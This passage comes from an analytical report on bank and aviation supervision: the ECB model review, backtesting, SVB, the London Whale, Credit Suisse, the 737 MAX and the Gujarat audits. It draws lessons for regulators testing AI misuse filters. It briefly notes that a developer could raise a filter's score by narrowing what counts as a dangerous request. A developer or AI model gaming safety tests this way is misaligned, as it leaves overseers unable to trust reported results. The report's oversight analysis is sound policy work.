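All of the credit investigations reviewed data quality. *Target quality review of internal risk models and how to inspect them* guides inspection teams in this work, which covers a set of mandatory variables and the systems that carry data from the bank's core records to the database behind the model. An examiner can compare the data at both ends and find, for example, that some defaulted loans have disappeared along the way. This comparison is close to reperformance. The investigators also assessed methods, such as how the bank calculated past losses and whether its data were representative of the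 loans in question. The ECB describes them inspecting the banks' models, not building rival ones. An examiner needs considerable training, but not a second model, to see that a bank has calculated past losses wrongly.

The ECB could also act without knowing the right answer. It has issued or is issuing 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them contain at least one "limitation", which restricts how a bank may use a model or requires the bank to hold more capital until it fixes the problem. These limitations matter because three-quarters of the orders to correct something gave the bank at least a year. An AI regulator could do the same with a filter whose tests are inadequate, for example by allowing a developer to offer the model only to customers it has vetted until better tests are available.

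The ECB estimates that its limitations and the model changes it approved during the project will raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. (Risk-weighted assets are the amounts lent multiplied by their risk weights.) At the basic 8% minimum, that means about €22 billion more capital. The ECB (2021) told the press that the review had found more risk than banks had previously estimated, but it was assessing its own project. The 12% also includes model changes that banks had applied to make, so not all of it can be credited to examiners catching errors. Some of the 5,800 findings reflected unclear rules or differences in how countries had interpreted them.

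Even with those deductions, this is good evidence that supervisors can find important faults in systems they did not build, if they have access, time and the power to demand records. It is weaker evidence that the models were accurate afterwards, because the review checked them mainly against the rules, and a model can comply with every rule and still be wrong. The 12% is far below the 76% that Behn and colleagues calculated for German loans. The two figures cover different years, banks and kinds of risk, so the gap does not show that the ECB missed most of the problem, though it may have.

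In the review, the ECB also tended to order banks to change a calculation when the rules said exactly how to do it, but when banks could design their own method, it more often ordered them to document, analyse or justify what they had done. That is understandable, because an examiner cannot easily call a method wrong when nobody has agreed on the right one. AI regulators will be in the same position for most safeguards, so their orders could lead to better documentation without changing the safeguards themselves.

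Banks' internal checks were often weak. Management Solutions reports that model validation departments often lacked adequate tests, including backtests, and that some were not properly independent. Some internal audit departments had too few skilled staff. This should worry American supervisors who now rely on a satisfactory audit department to confirm that a bank has fixed a problem.

### Checking a model by counting its mistakes

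Backtesting requires very little expertise because the supervisor does not have to know how a bank's trading model works. Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the breaches, or days when the actual loss was larger.

A correct model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year. In 1996 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors behind the agreements, adopted a scheme under which up to four breaches are acceptable. With five to nine, the bank normally has to hold more capital, and with ten or more the supervisor presumes the model is faulty. The extra capital can reach a third of the original amount.

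The following table gives the chance that a model passes with four breaches or fewer, if breaches on different days are independent.

| Share of days the model's figure really covers | Average breaches in 250 days | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 95% | 12.5 | Under 1% |

The scheme wrongly flags a correct model about 11% of the time, and it passes a model that produces breaches at twice the intended rate about 44% of the time. Accepting at most three breaches would lower the chance of passing the faulty model to about 26%, but raise the chance of flagging a correct one to about 24%. With 1,000 days of data, flagging models with 16 or more breaches would cut those chances to about 15% and 5%. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank will have changed what it trades and may have changed its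 model, as JPMorgan did in 2012 while building up a disastrous position.

A count of breaches also ignores their size, so a bank passes whether its losses exceed its model's figure three times by a few euros or once by enough to bankrupt it.

Backtesting works reasonably well for trading because the model makes a checkable prediction every day. Rare harms don't provide anything like that. Suppose a control has had no failures in *n* independent trials. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this record, set the chance of seeing no failures to 5%:

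(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a control passes *n* trials without a failure, the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In the earlier example, this rule put the miss rate for one kind of request below 1% after the filter blocked 300 requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the supervisor would need to see the filter block 3 million requests in a row. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would require about 4.7 million trials.

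Low risk is harder to demonstrate for disasters than for requests. To show that a catastrophe has less than a 1% chance of happening each year, a regulator would need about 300 years without one. If ten developers each had the same independent risk, the regulator would still need about 30 years without a catastrophe at any of them. The trials also have to resemble the real danger and be independent of each other, so 3 million rewordings of one request count as far fewer than 3 million trials.

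Banks have the same difficulty with borrowers who hardly ever default. The ECB found that banks had few defaults of their own in these portfolios, so they relied more on outside data, and some could not find representative data. The Basel Committee responded by restricting the use of models in the final version of Basel III, the agreement it wrote after the financial crisis. Banks can no longer use their own estimates of the loss after default for some of these portfolios. They also can no longer use internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud, system failures and human error. A misuse filter's failures resemble operational losses more than ordinary bad loans.

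### When the supervisor builds its own model

If banks understate their risks, the supervisor could make its own estimates. The Federal Reserve does this in its annual stress tests, which estimate how well large banks would withstand a severe recession. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities, the Federal Reserve runs its own models, and the projected losses help to set each bank's capital requirement. A bank with little capital therefore cannot improve its result by choosing a model that projects smaller losses.

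The Federal Reserve's stress tests are more independent than approving a bank's model, but they are not full replication, because the Fed mostly applies common models to all of the banks instead of rebuilding each bank's own. It also still depends on the data the banks send. A common model makes banks comparable but overlooks what is unusual about any one of them. It also can't be properly backtested, because severe recessions are rare.

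In an older American example, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) built a detailed stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. OFHEO, their specialist regulator, used the test to set their capital requirements from 2002. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take control of them in September 2008.

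*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found two main reasons why OFHEO's stress test failed. OFHEO never updated the equations that predicted mortgage defaults and early repayments, although the mortgage market was changing quickly, and its scenario assumed too small a fall in house prices. Each flaw made the test seriously underestimate the losses in the housing crash.

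OFHEO had the technical ability to build a model but no routine for checking it against new evidence and replacing it. Part of the difficulty was that the model was in a published regulation, which is slow to change and lets companies see exactly what the test will miss. A regulator that wrote a fixed set of filter tests into law would have the same problem, probably within months. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would be safer, although developers would reasonably complain that they did not know what standard they had to meet.

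An independent model therefore removes the firm's bias but adds the supervisor's own errors, and it does little to catch a mistake that the firm and supervisor share. Many American banks and their supervisors underestimated how far house prices could fall, so a second model from the same period might well have underestimated it too.

### Limiting what a model can change

A supervisor who cannot be sure that a model is right can limit how much depends on it. Basel III does this with a floor:

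risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the model's figure) and (72.5% of the standard figure)

The figure a bank uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure, which comes from fixed weights in the rules. If the standard figure is 100 and the bank's model gives 80, the bank uses 80. If the model gives 50, the bank uses 72.5. The European Union is phasing in this floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. Basel III also sets minimums for some of the estimates that go into a model. For most company loans, a bank may not put the probability of default below 0.05%.

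A floor reduces what a bank can gain by cheating. A bank whose honest figure is 80 can save at most 7.5 by biasing its model, even if the examiner misses the bias. In the earlier deterrence example, skimping saved the firm 10, so the supervisor had to detect at least 20% of bad controls to prevent it. If a floor cut the saving to 4, detecting 8% would be enough. Floors are therefore especially useful to a supervisor with limited expertise.

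Floors also have drawbacks. A bank at the floor gains nothing from measuring its risks more accurately, and it may prefer riskier loans within each group, which was the complaint about Basel I. Behn and colleagues still see their results as support for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. This conclusion is reasonable for models that set capital, though they did not try to weigh the German reform's harms against its benefits, such as more lending.

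For AI, a floor would be a set of protections that a developer has to keep however well its filter performs in tests. For example, a regulator could require identity checks for anyone who wants unfiltered help with advanced virology, even if the developer reports that its filter catches 99.9% of dangerous requests. Someone would still have to choose these protections, and AI has no equivalent of the standard risk weights to start from. But choosing a few basic protections probably takes less knowledge than judging whether the 99.9% figure is accurate.

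### American guidance on models, and on AI

American supervisors also have general guidance on how banks should manage their models, including those unrelated to capital. The three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. Where a theoretical review is impractical, the bank can compare the model with others or use techniques that help explain its outputs.

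The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's flaws, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. These people work for the bank or are hired by it, so the supervisor is relying on somebody else's expertise. An AI regulator could assess a developer's internal reviewers in the same way, by asking for cases in which they delayed or changed a release.

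Banks often buy models from other companies, which may not let them see the code, the data or the method. A bank in this position has much the same problem as a supervisor. The guidance says that its principles still apply, and that the bank should learn how the model was designed and how well it performs, then keep checking the results.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces things like text and images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI model. The agencies add that a bank's existing practices should guide its controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

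The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to consider how AI changes existing categories of risk, such as bad loans or operational failures, rather than treat it as a separate category.

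Its most useful idea for a supervisor with limited expertise is that a bank can classify an AI system by the consequences of failure and by how much the system can do without a person, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. An examiner can often work out what a system is allowed to do without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

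The framework is weaker on how to tell whether a control works. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. According to the firm's summary, some principles for ordinary models may help, but banks may need to adapt them because an AI system can give different answers to the same question and its supplier may keep updating it. An update can make earlier test results out of date, so the number of relevant trials falls back towards zero. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. By the 3/*n* rule, a bank can learn a lot about average performance in a few weeks, but a clean record over that period would tell it very little about the rare events.

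## Official inquiries into supervisory failures

After a rare disaster, investigators can often read memos, emails and examination letters that statistical studies leave out. These help them work out whether the supervisor missed the problem, misjudged its importance, or understood it and did not act. Official reports describe four such failures in detail, three involving banks and one involving the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose maker did much of the safety assessment on the government's behalf.

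### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

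The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year is worth about 76% of its face value once similar bonds pay 4.5%. The bank classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", so it could leave these losses out of its accounts unless it sold the bonds. By the third quarter of 2022, its unrealised losses came to 110% of its capital.

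On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after that. Officials closed the bank that day. In May the deposit insurer estimated its own loss at about $16.1 billion.

The bank had a measure that warned of this danger:

economic value of equity = value today of assets − value today of deposits and other debts

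The bank estimated how far the value of its equity would fall if interest rates rose, and set limits on the fall. The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its depositors will stay. Suppose a bank has assets of 200 and deposits of 185, and therefore equity of 15. When rates rise by one percentage point, assets and deposits each lose roughly 1% of their value for every year of their duration, which is the average wait for payment. If the assets have a duration of four years, they lose 8. If depositors stay for two years on average, the value of the deposits falls by 3.7, which is a gain for the bank because it can keep paying them low interest. Equity therefore falls by 4.3, or 29%.

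Suppose the bank changes its assumption from two years to three. The value of the deposits falls by 5.55 and equity falls by only 2.45, or 16%, although the bank owns the same bonds and owes the same customers. If the customers actually leave at once, equity falls by 8, or more than half.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. It had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The new assumption temporarily brought the bank's measured risk back within those limits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the assumption as poorly supported, because the bank had little historical data, unusual customers and many recent deposits. The bank was also removing hedges, contracts that would have protected it from rising rates.

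The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could pay customers during a run. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, the bank changed two sets of assumptions, which cut its estimated liquidity needs by about $13 billion. An AI developer could improve its filter's score just as easily by narrowing its definition of a dangerous request.

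### What supervisors knew about the bank

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, seven weeks after the failure. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough about the ones they identified. The table combines the review's chronology with the inspector general's.

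| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank was exceeding its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk | An examiner proposed an advisory, which is weaker than a finding; the rating for market risk stayed satisfactory |
| November 2021 | The bank's liquidity stress test and emergency funding plan were inadequate | Issued six findings, but postponed a downgrade for poor governance |
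| January to April 2022 | The bank was lengthening its assumption about deposits | Recorded no concern |
| June 2022 | Federal Reserve surveillance staff listed the bank among those with the highest unrealised losses | In August, examiners still cited its cash and bonds as a strength |
| August and September 2022 | The stress test showed large shortfalls | Did not materially change their view of the bank's liquidity |
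| November 2022 | The bank's model had predicted higher interest income, but income had fallen | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade for early 2023 |
| March 2023 | The bank was failing | An enforcement agreement was still in draft |

The Federal Reserve reports that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, excluding consumer matters. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Only one was about interest-rate risk, and it concerned the bank's model, not its bonds. The bank's internal papers suggested that managers were concentrating on answering findings instead of managing the risks behind them.

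The supervisors made serious errors of judgement. In August 2022 they wrote that the bank's "actual and post-stress liquidity positions reflect a sufficient buffer", although the bank's own stress test was showing that it did not have enough. They treated poor planning for a run as a weakness in management and did not take it as a reason to doubt that the bank could survive one. The inspector general blames a habit of concentrating on risk management and its processes more than on financial results. (US agencies have since turned away from findings about process.)

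More expertise would probably have helped, especially before 2021. One examiner used to cover the bank's interest-rate risk and investments, and sometimes its liquidity and models, in two or three weeks. Supervisors gave the bank the top rating for liquidity every year from 2017 to 2021. After it passed $100 billion in assets, a larger group that included specialists examined its liquidity and quickly found basic weaknesses. That group also had more time and a tougher programme of work, so expertise was not the only reason it succeeded.

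The new team then had trouble acting on what it found. In late 2021 it considered a downgrade for governance, but officials decided they needed more evidence because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. Staff told the investigators they felt pressure to gather more proof than before, though no formal policy required it. The planned enforcement agreement had to pass through several departments and a state agency. Supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

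The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 of the findings in *More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed* (GAO, March 2024) and concluded that examiners had clearly told the bank what to correct in every case. The weakness was in the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures, which directed examiners to consider how many findings were open but set no threshold. Officials told GAO that Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its supervisory programme. In a second report, GAO (2024) added that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards for governance and risk management may also have delayed stronger action.

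GAO recommended measurable criteria for escalation. Federal Reserve officials objected that these could limit examiners' discretion when new risks appear. The deposit insurer, the FDIC, adopted a sensible compromise in August 2023. If a bank has not corrected a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, the examiner must consider enforcement and justify in writing any decision not to recommend it. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, which would leave room for judgement but make it harder to leave a problem unresolved.

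### Ratings at other banks

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were not unusually slow. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, studied supervisory ratings before and during the rise in interest rates. They found that supervisors identified the most exposed banks and began to downgrade them, but only after the Federal Reserve had started raising rates. Nguyen (2024), in *Discussion*, points out that the downgrades affected only the ratings for liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

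Relying heavily on uninsured deposits did not make a bank more likely to be downgraded. Supervisors also reacted more to losses on bonds that a bank had labelled "available for sale" than to losses on those labelled "held to maturity". This makes some sense, because a bank that can hold a bond until it matures gets all its money back, but a bank facing a run may have to sell everything, regardless of the label. The supervisors seem to have paid too much attention to an accounting category that the bank had chosen.

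Downgraded banks later reduced their exposure to interest rates, so supervisors had some influence when they acted. Chicago Booth's *US bank regulators could have averted $9 billion in losses* reports the researchers' view that supervisors caught and contained some of the risk, but that the delay was expensive. The research is better evidence than any inquiry into a single bank because it includes banks that survived.

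### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. One of its London traders had built up positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the loss in March 2013, using the bank's emails, its recorded phone calls and its supervisor's files.

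The unit responsible, the Chief Investment Office, exceeded its limits on five measures of risk more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One of these measures was value at risk, the same kind of daily loss estimate that supervisors backtest. At the end of January the bank introduced a new value-at-risk model for the unit, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the unit back within its limit, and it kept adding to its positions. The bank's investigation later found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula contained a mistake.

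The OCC, the national bank supervisor, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. The bank left the portfolio's results out of some of its regular reports to them, and the OCC did not notice. But the OCC also received reports that the unit had exceeded its limit and that a new model would sharply reduce the estimate. Examiners did not ask why. They learned from newspapers in April how large the positions were, and at first accepted the bank's reassurances.

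The OCC failed mostly because it did not see the problem, partly because the bank withheld information. But it also failed to recognise the importance of the information it did receive. An examiner who could not build a value-at-risk model could still have asked why the measured risk had halved while the portfolio was growing, though more expertise would have helped in judging the bank's answer.

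### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse went through years of scandals and losses before customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022. In March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take it over. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, published its account of the crisis that December. It had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed correction, 113 of them high or critical risks. Since 2012 it had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank.

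These figures show that FINMA knew about the bank's weaknesses, and that a supervisor can make many findings and still achieve little. FINMA argued that it needed stronger powers. It could not fine banks, had limited scope to publicise its enforcement proceedings, and had no equivalent of the British rules that make named senior managers responsible for particular areas.

A Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry reported on the collapse of Credit Suisse in December 2024. It mainly blamed the bank's management but also criticized FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had given the bank important relief from capital rules in 2017. A change in how the parent company valued its subsidiaries would have reduced its capital, and FINMA let it leave much of the effect out of its regulatory figures, although FINMA already had the power to refuse. Without that relief, the parent company would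 have fallen short of its capital requirements before the collapse.

Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, quote the financial journalist Dirk Schütz, who wrote that FINMA approved all of the bank's board appointments in 2015 although the board had little banking expertise. This is one journalist's judgement, but together with the capital relief it suggests that weak powers explain only part of FINMA's failure.

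In a case about funds linked to the finance company Greensill, FINMA found that Credit Suisse had given it partly false and overly positive information. But supervisors failed mainly by not acting, or by acting many times with little effect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reading indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

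The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who are supposed to represent the FAA when they check its aircraft.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the aircraft's tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During testing, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the same part by up to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not know about the changes. Those responsible for pilot training, for example, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful it had become. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had also failed to tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds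 to respond to the software and found the result catastrophic.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that if the FAA's engineers had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because the software used the tail in a new way. That analysis would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA therefore had enough skill to find the danger but lacked the necessary facts. Its engineers would have needed to know a lot about aircraft, but they would not have had to rewrite the software.

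After the first crash, the FAA had far more information. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first. The failure in this period was one of judgement and action, since the FAA relied on pilots to handle an emergency that was much harder than it had assumed.

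### Whether supervisors mostly fail to act

| Case | Evidence from the firm | What the supervisor saw | What it did | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Risk models and stress tests with changed assumptions | Most of the weaknesses, from 2020 onwards | Issued many findings; delayed downgrades and enforcement | Not judging, then not acting |
| JPMorgan | Incomplete reports; a new model that halved measured risk | A breached limit and notice of the new model in January 2012, but not the size of the positions until April | Asked few questions before the press reports | Not seeing, partly not judging |
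| Credit Suisse | Some false or overly positive information | Hundreds of weaknesses over several years | Ordered corrections and took enforcement action, but also granted capital relief | Not acting effectively |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Safety assessments largely by Boeing's own staff; key changes and a test not disclosed | An incomplete description before approval; the danger after the first crash | Approved the aircraft, then let it keep flying | Not seeing, then not judging or acting |

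Failure to act best describes the supervision of Credit Suisse, and it also describes the last year or so at Silicon Valley Bank. At JPMorgan and Boeing, the supervisors lacked important facts until late on. These cases therefore do not support the claim that supervisory failures come mostly from not acting. Four cases are too few to estimate how common each failure is, and readers could reasonably classify them differently.

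A new review of Silicon Valley Bank appears to further support the claim. It found that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about key vulnerabilities, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). But "should have known" also covers supervisors who missed the vulnerabilities, which is a different failure from knowing about them and not acting.

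US supervisors usually act on failing banks, and they detect most of them in time. Correia and colleagues report that more than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 were already under a public enforcement action from a federal agency, compared with 35% of other banks. Examinations also more than doubled in frequency and length as failure approached. Most of those banks were failing because of bad loans, a familiar problem that develops slowly. Supervisors were much less prepared for the combination of falling bond values and a two-day deposit run at Silicon Valley Bank.

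The supervisor did not need to replicate the firm's control to find the problem in any of the four cases. Three of the cases involved a change that the supervisor didn't examine properly. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption about deposits, JPMorgan changed its risk model, and Boeing made its software more powerful. An AI regulator could require developers to report every change that improves a safety score or gives a system more power, along with the result under the old method. An examiner with modest expertise could then see which changes made the risk look smaller without reducing it. The regulator would still need to penalize concealment, because a firm that hides a change would leave it out of the report.

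### What inquiries cannot show

An inquiry starts after a disaster, so it doesn't show how often the same warning signs appear at firms where nothing goes wrong. Suppose 2 of 100 banks fail and both had more than 25 open findings. Investigators would call this an obvious warning. But if 15 of the 98 surviving banks also had more than 25 findings, a supervisor who closed every such bank would be wrong 15 times out of 17. Milder action, such as limiting the banks' growth, might still be worthwhile.

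The inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures in 2011 and found that managers had often pursued growth that outran their risk management. The Federal Reserve found the same problem at Silicon Valley Bank. But many fast-growing banks survive, and reviewing more failures provides no information about them. GAO's comparison of Silicon Valley Bank's number of findings with the average is more useful, though an average doesn't show how many healthy banks had as many.

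Hindsight also makes the important evidence easier to pick out. Investigators know that Silicon Valley Bank failed because of a deposit run and losses on its bonds, so they can go straight to the relevant documents. The bank's examiners were also dealing with weak computer security, poor internal audit and an ineffective board, any of which might have caused serious trouble. They postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. That was a bad choice, but it would have looked wiser if the bank had suffered a disastrous cyberattack.

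Inquiries based on supervisors' records may overstate how often supervisors saw a problem and did nothing, because investigators can find a worried memo that nobody answered, but the files contain nothing about a problem that nobody thought of. Emails and test results from the firm can fill this gap. The JPMorgan and Boeing inquiries relied heavily on such documents, which probably helps explain why they found so much that the supervisors hadn't been told.

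Supervisors sometimes investigate themselves. Barr oversaw supervision for the eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, then led the review of its failure. The review was frank about mistakes but also blamed a looser approach to supervision that began under an earlier vice chair. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes Barr's review as an internal exercise with limited time and scope. FINMA also reviewed its own work on Credit Suisse and concluded that it needed more powers.

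An outside review does not necessarily settle why supervision failed. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current vice chair for supervision, had wanted an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure since 2023, and she presented the first results in September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). Starling, the consulting firm that carried out the review, blames a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among supervisory staff, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Starling's preliminary report mainly assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

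Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They wrote that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 deregulation, and that Bowman had voted for it. Campbell reported in June that Starling's investigator said the work was about "facts, not politics". EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman has since cited the findings in testimony about restructuring supervision.

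Both reviews reached conclusions that suited the official responsible for them. Either could still be right, and deregulation and timid staff could both have contributed. Their account of what happened is more reliable than their explanations of why, because the inspector general and GAO largely confirm it. An AI regulator could make future inquiries more useful by having its examiners record what they decided not to check and why, and by asking investigators to review a few developers where nothing has gone wrong.

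## Field studies of auditors and of compliance on paper

Unlike inquiries, field studies of auditors can follow ordinary firms, including those that never have a disaster. In the best of these studies, researchers changed who paid the auditor and measured the effects.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed members with relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could lose them for filing false reports.

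The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and chose about half at random for a two-year reform with four parts:

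- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

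The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some of those factories without telling the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors often misreported particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the rechecks found only 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because factories cleaned up only as much as the law requires, the rechecks would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported some very clean factories as just under the limit, probably because writing down a number was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

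The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, and auditors still placed 39% of the reformed group's particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Greater skill among auditors can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The reform therefore gave the regulator much better information without requiring it to learn more about factories.

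About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

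Honest reports would probably have had less effect under a regulator reluctant to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these factories.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time.

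### What a recheck would be for an AI control

For a recheck in Gujarat, the college staff only had to repeat a measurement, sampling the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same standard procedure. The law had already set the limit, and the staff did not have to design a factory's pollution equipment or even understand it very well.

Some AI controls are easy to recheck in this way. If a developer reports that an AI agent cannot reach a certain database, a tester can have the agent try again. If the developer reports that its monitoring team responds to an alarm within ten minutes, a tester can trigger an alarm on a Sunday night and time the response.

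A misuse filter is harder to recheck. Sending the developer's 2,000 test requests again would mainly check its record-keeping. A better equivalent would be for a second tester to draw new requests from a large secret pool, send them to the filter in service, and score the answers by the same written rules as the first tester. Suppose an assessor reports a miss rate of 1%, and a recheck with 300 similar requests finds nine misses. If the true rate were 1%, fewer than one in 200 such rechecks would find nine or more. An official who knows nothing about filters could see that something was wrong, but finding out whether the assessor was dishonest, the filter had changed or the two samples differed would take more expertise.

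Experts would have to write the pool of test questions and replace them as developers learned what they were. They would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer, a much vaguer standard than milligrams of soot per cubic metre. The regulator could measure how much testers disagree by having two of them score the same answers separately.

The rest of the Gujarat reform requires no technical knowledge. A regulator could collect a fee from developers, choose the assessor and pay a fixed price that covers the work. The main obstacle is the number of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three or four organisations can test the most capable models, and they also hope to sell other services to the developers, assigning them at random will not make them independent.

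### Inspecting the auditors

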